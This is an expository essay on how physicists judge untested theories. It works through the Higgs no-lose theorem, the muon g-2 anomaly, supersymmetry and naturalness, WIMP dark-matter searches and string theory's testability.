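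On 4 July 2012, the teams at CMS and the other large detector, ATLAS, announced a new particle. In the papers that followed, ATLAS reported a mass of 126.0 GeV and a significance of 5.9σ, and CMS reported 125.3 GeV and 5.0σ. Both teams had seen it decay into pairs of photons and pairs of Z bosons. The mass is about an eighth of the 1977 bound.

Experimenters have since measured the particle's mass as 125.1 GeV, to within about 0.1 per cent, and found that it has no spin, as the theory requires. They have observed its interactions with W and Z bosons, top and bottom quarks, and tau leptons (the heaviest relatives of the electron), and have found evidence of its decay into muons. The measured strengths of these interactions agree with the theory, in the best cases to within 5 to 10 per cent.

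The self-interaction λ is much less certain. The measured mass implies a value of 0.13, but physicists can check this independently only by observing Higgs bosons produced in pairs. They had not done so when the LHC shut down in June 2026, and the limits still allowed a self-interaction several times stronger than predicted. They also have not fully tested the cancellation the theorem depends on. In 2025 ATLAS reported 3.3σ evidence for scattering in which at least one of the two W bosons was longitudinal, but could not yet pick out events in which both were.

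### Whether physicists trusted the Higgs for lack of alternatives

Dawid takes the Higgs boson as a case in which physicists had good reason to trust a theory before its decisive test. In his view, they were confident because a long search had found no satisfactory alternative, reasoning known as the no-alternatives argument. The obvious objection is that physicists did have alternatives and worked on them for decades.

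The best known was technicolor. Susskind's *Dynamics of Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in the Weinberg Salam Theory* (1978) called elementary particles without spin, such as the Higgs boson, a "serious flaw" in the theory. Susskind instead proposed a new strong force, with a natural energy scale of a few TeV, that would bind new particles into pairs. These pairs would fill the vacuum and give the W and Z their masses. Technicolor did not require a light Higgs boson, and in its simplest form it predicted the strong W scattering that the no-lose theorem allowed. In the 1990s, *Strong Coupling Electroweak Symmetry Breaking*, by Barklow, Burdman and colleagues, reviewed a family of such models and ways to test them.

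Not everyone was confident, either. Shortly before the LHC era, Chanowitz still described the origin of the W's mass as "completely unknown" in *The No-Higgs Signal*, and thought that nobody had yet considered some of the possibilities, probably. Quigg (2007), one of the three theorists who derived the 1977 bound, warned against treating the Higgs boson as the only thing the LHC might discover. Stephen Hawking bet $100 that nobody would find the Higgs boson.

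Dawid can fairly reply that the argument requires only a lack of *satisfactory* rivals. Technicolor had to be extended to give quarks and leptons their masses, and the extended models tended to predict rare transformations of quarks that experiments did not find. Precision measurements during the 1990s counted further against technicolor and favoured a light Higgs boson. But this means that much of the confidence in the Higgs boson came from data, so the history gives only limited support to the idea that a failed search for alternatives can justify trust by itself.

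Because of the no-lose theorem, physicists also did not need such trust to plan the LHC. Those who favoured technicolor had as much reason to want the machine as those who expected a Higgs boson, so they could all support pursuing the question without accepting a particular answer.

### A guarantee that lapsed

A later no-lose theorem depended on the muon, a particle like the electron but about 207 times heavier. A muon acts as a tiny magnet, whose strength physicists express by a number *g*. This number would be exactly 2 without short-lived quantum fluctuations, which raise it by about 0.1 per cent. Every kind of particle that interacts with the muon contributes to these fluctuations, including any undiscovered ones. A difference between the measured and calculated values of *a* = (*g* − 2)/2 could therefore reveal new particles.

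In 2021 the measured value of *a* exceeded the calculated one by (2.79 ± 0.76) × 10<sup>−9</sup>, a discrepancy of 3.7σ. Capdevilla, Curtin and colleagues (2021), in *A No-Lose Theorem for Discovering the New Physics of (g-2)_μ*, asked how heavy the particles responsible could be. Heavier particles have less effect on the muon unless they interact with it more strongly, and the rule that probabilities cannot exceed one limits how strong the interaction can be. They sorted the possible explanations into two groups:

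- **New particles that feel none of the known forces except gravity.** Their mass could be at most about 3 TeV. A muon collider of that energy would find them unless they were very light, in which case smaller experiments would.
- **Explanations involving new particles that feel the electroweak force.** At least one electrically charged particle would have to lie below about 100 TeV, or below about 10 TeV under further assumptions, including naturalness.

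Capdevilla and colleagues also considered the case in which a 30 TeV muon collider produced no new particles directly. Its collisions would still yield an unusual number of Higgs bosons accompanied by photons. They began by assuming that the discrepancy was real, and acknowledged in a footnote that some calculations showed none.

Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, measured the muon's magnetism by storing muons in a magnetic ring. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives a result with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion, less than a quarter of the uncertainty in the earlier experiment at Brookhaven. The measured value hardly moved, but the calculated value shifted because theorists changed how they estimated the contribution of quarks and the particles made from them.

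The older calculation derived this contribution from experiments in which electrons and positrons annihilate into such particles. In 2023 the Russian experiment CMD-3 produced results that conflicted with the earlier data. Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, judged that the measurements were now too inconsistent to combine. They relied instead on lattice calculations, which divide space and time into a fine grid and compute the effects of the strong force from its basic equations. This reduced the difference between measurement and theory to (0.38 ± 0.63) × 10<sup>−9</sup>, which is consistent with zero.

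Some doubt remains because nobody has explained why the older data disagree. Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, calculated a smaller part of the same contribution and found a 4.6σ conflict with the annihilation data excluding CMD-3. Aguillard and colleagues say that physicists must resolve this before they can make a firm comparison between the measurement and theory. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, estimate that the calculation must become four times more precise to make full use of Fermilab's result.

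The reasoning of Capdevilla and colleagues still holds, but it no longer guarantees a maximum mass. In their formula, this limit rises as the discrepancy shrinks. The new central value raises it from 100 TeV to about 270 TeV, and if the discrepancy is zero, there is no limit. The 1977 theorem was more secure because it started from the W boson's mass and interactions, for which physicists had much broader evidence than a single 3.7σ discrepancy.

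### Whether any proposed collider has a guarantee

No proposed collider is now guaranteed to find a new particle. With a Higgs boson of 125 GeV, the amplitude for W scattering levels off at about 0.01, so the calculation that once failed near 1 TeV now gives valid probabilities at any energy a collider could reach.

The theory may have a problem at much higher energies. *Unanswered Questions in the Electroweak Theory* (2009) estimated that it could remain consistent up to very high energies if the Higgs mass lay between about 134 and 180 GeV. The measured mass is slightly below this range. Later calculations suggest that λ becomes negative somewhere above 10<sup>10</sup> GeV, which would make the vacuum unstable in principle. But the vacuum's expected lifetime is far longer than the age of the universe, so even this instability does not require new particles.

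A guarantee could return if the Higgs boson interacted with other particles slightly differently from the theory's prediction. *A new Higgs effective field theory and the new no-lose theorem* (2021) shows that in that case the cancellation would be incomplete, and the calculated probabilities would again become impossible at some energy. If the Higgs boson's interaction with W bosons were 5 per cent weaker than predicted, the calculated value of *a*<sub>0</sub> would reach one at about 8 TeV, or at about 17 TeV if the shortfall were 1 per cent. Physicists could therefore use precise measurements at one collider to work out how powerful the next one must be, but they have found no deviation so far.

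Other evidence shows that the standard theory is incomplete. Astronomers infer that most of the matter in the universe is dark matter, which the known particles cannot account for, but their observations do not determine the mass of whatever it is made of. Physicists who expected the LHC to find more than the Higgs boson relied mainly on naturalness, an expectation about what a good theory should look like. A theory can violate naturalness without giving impossible probabilities.

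## Supersymmetry and WIMP dark matter after null results

Many physicists who expected the LHC to find more than the Higgs boson thought it would find supersymmetry. The theory offered an explanation for the Higgs boson's unnaturally small mass and a candidate for dark matter, a weakly interacting massive particle (WIMP). Experimenters have searched for supersymmetry and WIMPs since the 1980s and have confirmed neither. No theorem guaranteed a discovery, so physicists disagree about how much the failed searches count against the two ideas.

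### Supersymmetry and the hierarchy problem

Particles are either fermions, such as electrons and quarks, which have half-integer spin, or bosons, such as photons and the Higgs boson, which have whole-number spin. Supersymmetry, which dates from the early 1970s, relates the two kinds by giving every particle a superpartner whose spin differs by one-half. Quarks have squarks as partners, the gluon (which carries the strong force) has the gluino, and Higgs bosons have higgsinos. Some of the electrically neutral superpartners mix to form neutralinos. In many versions, a rule called R-parity prevents the lightest superpartner from decaying, so neutralinos left over from the Big Bang could make up the dark matter.

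If supersymmetry were exact, each particle would have the same mass as its superpartner, and physicists would have found the electron's superpartner long ago. Theorists therefore assume that something breaks the symmetry and makes the superpartners heavier. The Minimal Supersymmetric Standard Model (MSSM), the version with the fewest new particles, includes terms that do this but does not fix the size of those terms, so superpartner masses could be 200 GeV or close to the Planck scale.

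The expectation that they would lie near the electroweak scale came from the hierarchy problem. Wells (2025), in *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems*, writes the Higgs mass parameter *m* as

$$m^2=m_0^2+g_0^2\Lambda^2$$

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the value before quantum corrections, *g*<sub>0</sub> measures how strongly the Higgs boson interacts, and Λ is the energy up to which the theory holds. If Λ is the Planck scale, the two terms on the right must cancel to more than thirty decimal places to leave a mass near 100 GeV. Susskind objected to elementary particles without spin because of this sensitivity.

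Bosons and fermions contribute to the correction with opposite signs. In a supersymmetric theory, each particle's contribution cancels its superpartner's, except for a remainder that grows with the square of the superpartner's mass. If the superpartners are heavy, the remainder is large and the theory again needs an unexplained cancellation. Naturalness therefore gives a reason to expect that superpartners, if they exist, are light enough for the LHC to produce.

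Some physicists doubt that the problem is real. Wells notes that the cancellation disappears from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles, under another common way of handling infinities. He also notes that Kenneth Wilson, whose work had inspired the argument, disowned it in 2004. Wells considers a second version of the problem more serious. If nature contains many very heavy particles that interact with the Higgs boson, their effects must cancel, however physicists calculate them. But nobody has observed such particles.

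### How fine-tuning grows with mass

In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice proposed a way to measure how delicate a cancellation is. Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, gives the definition as

$$\Delta=\max_i\left|\frac{\partial\ln O}{\partial\ln x_i}\right|$$

where *O* is an observable quantity and the *x*<sub>i</sub> are the theory's inputs. If Δ is 50, a change of 1 per cent in the most sensitive input changes the observable by about 50 per cent. Barbieri and Giudice applied the measure to the electroweak scale and treated a value of 10 as the most that a natural theory should have.

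Top squarks usually matter most, because the top quark interacts more strongly with the Higgs boson than any other known particle does. Suppose that both of the top quark's superpartners have mass *m*. The mass of the Z boson, which can stand for the electroweak scale, is then roughly

$$M_Z^2\approx\frac{3y_t^2}{2\pi^2}\,m^2\ln\frac{\Lambda}{m}-C$$

Here *y*<sub>t</sub>, which is close to 1, is the strength of the top quark's interaction with the Higgs boson, and Λ is now the energy at which the superpartners acquire their masses. The other contributions, *C*, must cancel most of the first term if *m* is large. Taking *m*<sup>2</sup> as the input and ignoring the slow change in the logarithm gives

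$$\Delta\approx\frac{3y_t^2}{2\pi^2}\,\frac{m^2}{M_Z^2}\,\ln\frac{\Lambda}{m}$$

For top squarks of 1 TeV and Λ = 100 TeV, this is 0.152 × 120 × 4.6, or about 84.

| Top-squark mass | Δ if Λ = 100 TeV | Δ if Λ = 10<sup>16</sup> GeV |
|---|---|---|
| 200 GeV | 5 | 23 |
| 500 GeV | 24 | 140 |
| 1 TeV | 84 | 550 |
| 5 TeV | 1,400 | 13,000 |

Top squarks would have to be lighter than about 300 GeV in the first case and 130 GeV in the second to keep Δ below 10. Using *m* instead of *m*<sup>2</sup> as the input would double every number in the table.

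Profumo considers this dependence on convention the measure's main weakness. In one dark matter model he obtains a Δ of 1.3 or 48 for the same physics, depending on which quantities he treats as inputs. He argues that only the general form of the relationship is objective, such as whether the observable varies as a power or an exponential of the input. In the example above, the conventions change the numbers but not the roughly quadratic growth. Profumo also objects to treating Δ as a measure of improbability. That would require knowing how likely each input value was to begin with, which observers cannot measure from a single universe.

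The MSSM allows its lightest Higgs boson a mass of at most about 135 GeV, so a measured mass of 150 GeV would have refuted it. The Higgs boson was discovered with a mass of 125 GeV, which is within this limit but requires heavy top squarks. Jeanty and Lee (2026), in *Rare and Experimentally Challenging Supersymmetry Signatures*, put their masses above about 1 TeV if the two top squarks mix strongly, and above about 5 TeV otherwise. Both values imply tuning far above Barbieri and Giudice's limit. According to the *Physics Briefing Book* (2025), which informs European planning for future colliders, the Higgs mass suggests that the MSSM's top squarks are beyond the LHC's reach.

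### Searches at LEP, the Tevatron and the LHC

LEP, CERN's previous collider, ran until 2000 and excluded most charged superpartners up to about 100 GeV. The Tevatron at Fermilab, which collided protons with antiprotons until 2011, excluded gluinos up to roughly 300 GeV. When the LHC began taking data in 2010, its searches concentrated on superpartners that it would produce in large numbers and that would be easy to distinguish from known particles.

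Experimenters typically look for collisions that produce a pair of gluinos or squarks. Each would decay in stages into ordinary particles and a neutralino, which would escape undetected. The visible particles' momentum perpendicular to the beams would therefore not add up to zero. Neutrinos can produce the same imbalance, so experimenters estimate how many such events known processes would cause and look for an excess.

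*Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (Sekmen, 2025) reviews dozens of searches in data from 2015 to 2018, none of which found a significant excess. Searches that added data from 2022 and 2023 have not found one either. One of them, *Search for direct pair production of top squarks in pp collisions* (2026), found slightly more events than expected, but the excess was small enough to be a chance fluctuation. In November 2026 CMS published another null result, *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production* (2026).

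Experimenters usually state their limits for simplified models, in which only a few superpartners are light and all decay in a specified way. The limits below are at 95 per cent confidence. The ATLAS figures are from Greco (2026), *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector*. The CMS figures are from *Search for new physics using single-lepton events with high multiplicities of jets* (2026) and *Search for top squarks in final states with many light-flavor jets* (2025).

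| Particle | Assumed decay | Excluded up to |
|---|---|---|
| Gluino | Through partners of the tau lepton, to a stable neutralino (ATLAS) | 2.25 TeV |
| Gluino | To quarks alone, violating R-parity (CMS) | 1.89 TeV |
| Top squark | To a top quark and a massless neutralino (ATLAS) | 1.23 TeV |
| Top squark | To a top or charm quark and a neutralino not much lighter than itself (ATLAS) | 0.60 TeV |
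| Top squark | To a top quark and three lighter quarks, violating R-parity (CMS) | 0.70 TeV |

The limits are weaker in the last two rows because these decays leave little missing momentum. Since the production rate of superpartners falls steeply with their mass, more collisions at the same energy will raise the limits only gradually.

### How physicists responded

In 2000 a group of physicists in Copenhagen bet on whether anyone would find a superpartner within about a decade. They later extended the deadline because the LHC had started late, and in 2016 those who had bet on supersymmetry, including the Nobel laureate David Gross, paid in cognac. The extension did not evade the test, since the LHC's searches had only just begun. By fixing a date in advance, both sides did something close to what Popper asked of a theory's defenders and critics.

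Others raised the expected masses. Jeanty and Lee accept that experiments have ruled out superpartners at the electroweak scale. But they point out that new particles, such as the charm quark, have sometimes appeared about ten times above the scale that hinted at them, and conclude that physicists should have looked at 1 TeV all along. This is an adjustment after the fact. The precedents are older than the LHC, but many physicists hoped to find superpartners at LEP, which they would not have done if they had been guided by those precedents.

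Models with much heavier superpartners are harder to classify. In split supersymmetry, squarks are extremely heavy, but gluinos and neutralinos may be light enough to find. Theorists proposed it in 2004, openly giving up naturalness but keeping the dark matter candidate. The LHC had not yet started, so the proposal could not have been a response to its results, although LEP had already made natural versions of supersymmetry less plausible. Split supersymmetry also makes the distinctive prediction that gluinos should travel a measurable distance before decaying, because they can decay only through the heavy squarks. Sekmen reports that CMS has excluded some long-lived gluinos up to 2.5 TeV.

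*Probing the Supersymmetric Grand Unified Theories with Anomaly Mediation* (2026) presents a model of this general type, in which gluinos mostly have masses of several TeV. The paper leaves the search for them to a 100 TeV collider, which could find them at masses up to 11 or 17 TeV, depending on how they decay. No such collider exists, but the model also predicts proton decay, which the Hyper-Kamiokande detector in Japan could observe. An indirect test like this makes the delay easier to defend, because the theory could fail before anyone builds the collider.

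Experimenters have turned to less common forms of supersymmetry. Searches under the simplest assumptions found no strong evidence, so recent ones cover long-lived particles and superpartners with nearly equal masses (Kwon 2025, *Supersymmetry searches at ATLAS and CMS*). Greco says that versions with additional particles become more interesting as the limits on the minimal version rise. Theorists had considered many of these possibilities before the LHC, and it makes sense to check them. However, supersymmetry is not as probable as it was before the searches, because excluding some versions of a theory makes the remaining versions more likely relative to the excluded ones but makes the theory as a whole less likely.

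Some physicists gave up on naturalness. Giudice, who had helped devise the measure, wrote of a "post-naturalness era", and the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder called efforts to solve naturalness problems "a waste of time". This response accepts the null results instead of explaining them away, but it leaves anyone who still believes in supersymmetry with much less reason to expect superpartners at any particular mass.

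Profumo takes the talk of a crisis as a sign that physicists had trusted naturalness more than their arguments justified. He thinks the failure of a reasonable but uncertain expectation should not make a field doubt its purpose. His inference is not very strong, because physicists had built careers and planned experiments around the expectation, which alone could explain their disorientation.

### The WIMP calculation

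The case for WIMPs rests on a separate calculation, which predicts how many of them should have survived from the early universe:

1. In the hot early universe, collisions between ordinary particles create pairs of WIMPs as fast as WIMPs annihilate one another.
2. Once the temperature *T*, in units of energy, drops below the WIMP mass *m*, few collisions have enough energy to create new pairs. Annihilation continues, and the number of WIMPs falls roughly as *e*<sup>−*m*/*T*</sup>.
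3. The universe is expanding, so the remaining WIMPs meet less and less often. When the temperature reaches about one-twentieth of the WIMP mass, annihilation practically stops. Physicists call this freeze-out.
4. From then on the number of WIMPs stays nearly constant, while the expansion spreads them out.

The outcome depends mainly on the annihilation rate ⟨σ*v*⟩, the average product of the annihilation cross-section and the relative speed of the particles. A cross-section is the effective target area that one particle presents to another. To a good approximation,

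$$\Omega h^2\approx0.1\times\frac{3\times10^{-26}\ \text{cm}^3/\text{s}}{\langle\sigma v\rangle}$$

where Ω*h*<sup>2</sup> is a standard measure of the present density of dark matter. Faster annihilation leaves fewer survivors. The Planck satellite measured a density of 0.120, so the required rate is about 2.5 × 10<sup>−26</sup> cm<sup>3</sup>/s, which physicists usually round to 3 × 10<sup>−26</sup>.

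A particle that interacts through the weak force should annihilate at a rate of roughly α<sup>2</sup>/*m*<sup>2</sup>, where α is the strength of the force, about 1/30, and *m* is the particle's mass. For a mass of 650 GeV this gives 2.6 × 10<sup>−9</sup> GeV<sup>−2</sup>, or 3 × 10<sup>−26</sup> cm<sup>3</sup>/s. Astronomical observations of dark matter therefore pointed to the same range of masses as naturalness had, although the two arguments were independent. Physicists called this the WIMP miracle. It seemed to support supersymmetry because physicists had developed that theory for reasons other than explaining dark matter.

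The match is only approximate. For a WIMP mass of 100 GeV, the same estimate gives an annihilation rate about forty times too high, and WIMPs would make up only about 2 per cent of dark matter. The calculation also fixes the annihilation rate, not the mass, so a lighter particle with a weaker interaction could have the same abundance.

Profumo applies the Barbieri–Giudice measure to this calculation as well. An ordinary WIMP has a Δ of at most about 5. The value rises to about 48 if the WIMP needs a slightly heavier particle to help it annihilate, and to about 6,500 if its mass must be almost exactly half that of another particle. Some candidates that are not WIMPs are less finely tuned by this measure. For example, one type of axion, a very light hypothetical particle, has a Δ of 1.19. Naturalness therefore gives no special reason to prefer WIMPs as dark matter, even if one accepts the measure.

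### Direct detection

If the dark matter in our galaxy consists of WIMPs, they are passing through the Earth all the time. Kahlhoefer, von Krosigk and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting dark matter*, give a standard density of 0.3 GeV per cubic centimetre and a typical speed of 238 kilometres per second. For a WIMP mass of 100 GeV, this means that about 70,000 pass through each square centimetre every second. The expected number of collisions in a detector is

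$$N\approx\frac{\rho_0}{m_\chi}\,v\,\sigma\,N_T\,t$$

where ρ<sub>0</sub> is the density of dark matter, *m*<sub>χ</sub> the WIMP's mass, *v* its speed, σ its cross-section for hitting a nucleus, *N*<sub>T</sub> the number of nuclei and *t* the running time. At the speed above, a 100 GeV WIMP can give a xenon nucleus at most about 30 keV (30,000 eV).

The most sensitive detectors contain several tonnes of liquid xenon with a layer of xenon gas above it. A recoiling nucleus produces a flash of light and frees some electrons. An electric field pulls the electrons up into the gas, where they cause a second flash. Experimenters use the time between the flashes and the pattern of light on the sensors to locate the collision, and they discard events near the walls, where most of the background occurs. The relative brightness of the two flashes distinguishes a recoiling nucleus from a recoiling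 electron, which usually indicates ordinary radioactivity. The detectors are deep underground to shield them from cosmic rays.

Kahlhoefer and colleagues list the strongest published limits on collisions that do not depend on the spin of the nucleus, the simplest kind. Exposure is the mass of xenon multiplied by the running time.

| Experiment | Exposure (tonne-years) | Lowest excluded cross-section per proton or neutron (cm<sup>2</sup>) | WIMP mass at that point |
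|---|---|---|---|
| LZ (United States) | 4.2 | 2.2 × 10<sup>−48</sup> | 40 GeV |
| XENONnT (Italy) | 3.1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>−47</sup> | 30 GeV |
| PandaX-4T (China) | 1.54 | 1.6 × 10<sup>−47</sup> | 40 GeV |

If the WIMP cross-section were at the LZ limit, only four or five WIMPs would have struck a nucleus during the whole exposure, including collisions too weak to detect. LZ has already passed the sensitivity of 3 × 10<sup>−48</sup> cm<sup>2</sup> that *Construction and Science of SURF* (2026) gives as the experiment's goal for a run lasting until about 2028. The density of dark matter near the Sun is uncertain by about a factor of two, so the limits are too.

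The first detectors, in the late 1980s, used germanium and excluded cross-sections down to roughly 10<sup>−41</sup> cm<sup>2</sup>. The best limit has since improved by a factor of several million. The early detectors were sensitive enough to rule out one simple candidate, a heavy neutrino that scatters by exchanging Z bosons. Many of the WIMPs that theorists later preferred scatter by exchanging Higgs bosons, which happens much less often. Xenon detectors have now excluded a large share of these too.

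For more than two decades, the DAMA/LIBRA collaboration in Italy has claimed a dark matter signal, based on an event rate that rises and falls over the year, as it should if the Earth moves through a cloud of dark matter. Other detectors have ruled out most of the usual interpretations of this signal. DAMA/LIBRA's defenders can less easily blame differences in apparatus than Weber could, because COSINE-100 used the same detector material, sodium iodide, and its search for recoiling nuclei found no significant excess.

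### An unexplained event and its explanations

On 1 September 2026 the LZ collaboration announced a single event that it could not easily explain. *Dark Matter at the Kinematic Edge* (2026), which draws on the LZ data, dates the event to 16 June 2023 and places it far from the signals that recoiling electrons normally produce. The recoil energy was about 248 keV, where LZ expected 0.011 background events. After allowing for the range of possible signals it had considered, LZ put the significance at 2.6σ, below the usual threshold for evidence. "We are not claiming to have seen dark matter," the collaboration's spokesperson, Rick Gaitskell, said in SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026).

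An ordinary WIMP does not fit the LZ recoil well. *Boosted dark particles and the LZ nuclear recoil event* (2026) points out that a WIMP heavy enough to cause this recoil should also have caused many weaker ones, which LZ did not see. Theorists quickly offered alternatives, and *Exothermic dark matter and the 248 keV nuclear recoil in LUX-ZEPLIN* (2026) cites about a dozen. Several involve inelastic dark matter, in which the particle changes into a slightly heavier or lighter form when it collides. Theorists can choose the mass difference to match the observed energy, so agreement with one event is weak evidence for any of these models.

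Some of the proposed explanations have other consequences that physicists can check. Bose, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LUX-ZEPLIN's Stairway to Heaven*, considered dark matter that annihilates inside the Sun after being captured there. Existing neutrino measurements rule out large ranges of WIMP masses for interactions that could explain the event. *Probing LZ-Motivated TeV Higgsino Dark Matter through Heavier Sparticles at LHC* (2026) examines a higgsino of 1.1 TeV, the mass at which higgsinos would account for all the dark matter. If this higgsino is the right explanation, LHC data already exclude gluinos below about 2.21 TeV. LZ is still running, and further events could support or rule out several of the proposals.

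### The neutrino background

Larger detectors will not improve the limits indefinitely. Neutrinos from the Sun and the Earth's atmosphere also bounce off nuclei, and rock cannot block them. Neutrinos from the decay of boron-8 in the Sun produce nearly the same recoils as a WIMP of 5 or 6 GeV, while atmospheric neutrinos produce recoils like those of heavier WIMPs. Physicists use the term "neutrino fog" for the range of cross-sections where neutrinos obscure a WIMP signal.

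Detectors have begun to enter the neutrino fog. According to *Light Mediators at the Neutrino-Dark Matter Frontier* (2026), LZ has seen recoils from boron-8 neutrinos at 4.5σ, XENONnT at 3.3σ and PandaX-4T at 2.64σ. *Probing the Solar 8B Neutrino Fog with XENONnT* (2026) reports that a 93 per cent increase in exposure improved the experiment's sensitivity to a 5 GeV WIMP by only 10 per cent. The improvement would have been about 93 per cent with no background, and about 39 per cent with a background of precisely known size. The actual gain was smaller partly because physicists do not know exactly how many neutrino recoils to subtract.

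For WIMPs of 40 GeV or more, the fog begins at lower cross-sections, so detectors still have room to improve. Physicists are planning XLZD, a successor to LZ with several times as much xenon. Beyond that, they would need another way to distinguish WIMPs from neutrinos, such as measuring the direction of the recoils.

### What a null result refutes

Each of these searches tests a combination of assumptions. A search for gluinos, for example, assumes a mass, a pattern of decays and a lightest superpartner, and a null result permanently rules out that combination. Searches have ruled out most of the combinations that satisfied Barbieri and Giudice's fine-tuning limit of 10. Superpartners could still exist at some unspecified mass, but no search could refute that claim, just as no search could refute Popper's example of the claim that there is a ceremony that summons the devil.

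How far belief in supersymmetry should fall after a null result at the LHC depends on the masses at which physicists expected to find superpartners. Suppose two physicists each gave supersymmetry a probability of 50 per cent before the LHC. The first relied on naturalness and thought the LHC would have an 80 per cent chance of finding superpartners if they existed. The second thought superpartners could have almost any mass and put the chance at 10 per cent. After the null result, the first should lower the probability to about 17 per cent, and the second only to about 47 per cent. Both positions are consistent, but no one can consistently argue for a search on the first physicist's assumptions and then interpret its failure on the second's.

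Defenders of supersymmetry can point to many possibilities that remain untested. Sekmen describes a study that tested about 500,000 versions of the MSSM, varying 19 parameters, against a selection of CMS searches. A group of models with charged superpartners below 1 TeV survived, even after the study added limits from dark matter and a loose limit on tuning. In these models, the lightest superpartners differ in mass by only about 1 GeV, so their decays release too little energy to detect easily. Light higgsinos have this property, and Sekmen considers higgsino masses up to about 1 TeV well motivated. Jeanty and Lee add that a discovery can depend on small details. They suggest that experimenters might have found the Higgs boson 5 to 20 years earlier if its mass had been 30 per cent higher or lower.

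These are good reasons to keep looking, but they do less to show that supersymmetry is likely. With the Higgs boson, physicists knew that something had to appear by about 1 TeV, so every failed search narrowed a fixed range. Supersymmetry has no such upper limit. Wells describes discovery at the LHC as a hope, and thinks that superpartner masses as high as the PeV scale (1,000 TeV) might be tolerable.

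The WIMP hypothesis is easier to refute in one respect, because a particle left over from freeze-out can have a mass of at most roughly 100 TeV. This maximum follows from the rule that probabilities cannot exceed one, which limits how fast WIMPs can annihilate. Telescopes also test the annihilation rate by looking for gamma rays from places rich in dark matter, and they have excluded the predicted rate for some WIMPs lighter than about 100 GeV. Underground detectors look for WIMPs hitting nuclei, but the freeze-out calculation does not determine how often this happens. A pure higgsino could therefore have the right abundance and still scatter too rarely for LZ to have seen it. Refuting WIMPs would not refute dark matter, since axions or small black holes from the early universe could account for it.

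Because experiments leave so much open, some may wish to defend naturalness on non-empirical grounds. Profumo considers two of the arguments associated with Dawid. The first explains why it can be rational to trust an untested idea. Profumo replies that this does not explain why physicists trusted a numerical threshold, or why its failure shook them so much. The second appeals to past successes, such as the naturalness arguments that correctly indicated the mass range of the charm quark. But Profumo points out that these arguments relied on specific symmetries and on how sensitive a quantity was to physics at higher energies. They did not depend on taking a large Δ as a sign that a theory was improbable, so their success does not support that inference.

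Profumo concludes that a non-empirical defence can justify only the structural part of naturalness, which he accepts for the Higgs mass. This helps naturalness less than it may seem to because, by his own account, the structural part led physicists to expect new particles near 1 TeV, and the LHC has not found them.

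## String theory and the arguments for trusting it untested

Supersymmetry is central to string theory, but the theory does not fix the masses of the superpartners, so the LHC's failure to find them has not refuted it. No other experiment within reach is likely to provide a decisive test either. Many string theorists nevertheless think the theory has a good chance of being right, at least in part. Dawid wrote *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) to explain and defend their confidence, and much of the later dispute over non-empirical assessment has been about that book.

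### What the theory claims

String theory first appeared in 1968, as a description of the strong nuclear force. Each way a string can vibrate appears as a different kind of particle. One vibration of a closed string, which forms a loop, would appear as a particle with no mass and twice the spin of a photon. Physicists had no use for such a particle in describing the strong force, which another theory soon explained better. But the graviton, the hypothetical particle that carries gravity, should have exactly these properties, and in 1974 theorists proposed that string theory was really a theory of gravity.

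String theory's equations are consistent only if space has nine dimensions. Six of them must be curled up so tightly that nobody has detected them, and their shape determines which particles and forces we observe. The theory appears to allow an enormous number of shapes, a set physicists call the landscape, and nobody knows which of them, if any, describes our universe.

### Why its effects lie near the Planck scale

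The vibrations of a string have masses of roughly √*n* × *M*<sub>s</sub>, where *n* is 0, 1, 2 and so on, and *M*<sub>s</sub> is the string scale. All the known particles would correspond to *n* = 0, and their comparatively tiny masses would come from other effects. Experiments that reached the string scale would start to produce the heavier vibrations, and this long series of new particles with higher and higher spins would be the clearest sign of strings.

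Since the theory has to reproduce gravity at its observed strength, the string scale depends on the Planck scale, *M*<sub>P</sub>. Leaving out numerical factors, the relation is

$$M_P^2\approx\frac{M_s^2}{g_s^2}\times\frac{V}{\ell_s^6}$$

Here *g*<sub>s</sub> is the string coupling, which measures how readily strings split and join, *V* is the volume of the six curled-up dimensions and ℓ<sub>s</sub> is the length of a string. If the extra dimensions are about as large as a string, the last factor is about 1, and a coupling of 0.1 gives a string scale of about 10<sup>18</sup> GeV. At lower energies strings behave almost exactly like points. The difference is typically no larger than the square of the ratio of the energy to the string scale, which for the LHC is about one part in 10<sup>28</sup>.

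Larger extra dimensions would allow a lower string scale, because gravity would spread out into them and become weaker. To lower the string scale to 10 TeV with the same coupling, each of the six extra dimensions would have to be about 50,000 string lengths across. Theorists took such models seriously because they would also remove the hierarchy problem. Experimenters at the LHC have looked for string vibrations at energies of several TeV and found none, which excludes the versions that are easiest to test but doesn't affect the usual expectation of a higher string scale.

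### Why theorists cannot derive its predictions

String theory faces another difficulty besides the need for a bigger collider. Dawid and Franzmann (2025) acknowledge in *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* that it still has no full formulation. Physicists instead use a method of approximation called perturbation theory. They start with strings that move freely, then add corrections for strings that split or join once, twice and so on. Each further correction contains a higher power of the string coupling, so the method works only if the coupling is small.

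Particle physicists use perturbation theory too, but they have a complete set of equations for it to approximate. When it fails, as it does for the strong force at low energies, they can apply other methods to those equations, such as the lattice calculations that changed the prediction for the muon's magnetic moment. String theorists have the approximation but not the complete equations. The theory's own dynamics should also determine the coupling, which is not a fixed constant, so a physicist who assumes that it is small has assumed part of the answer.

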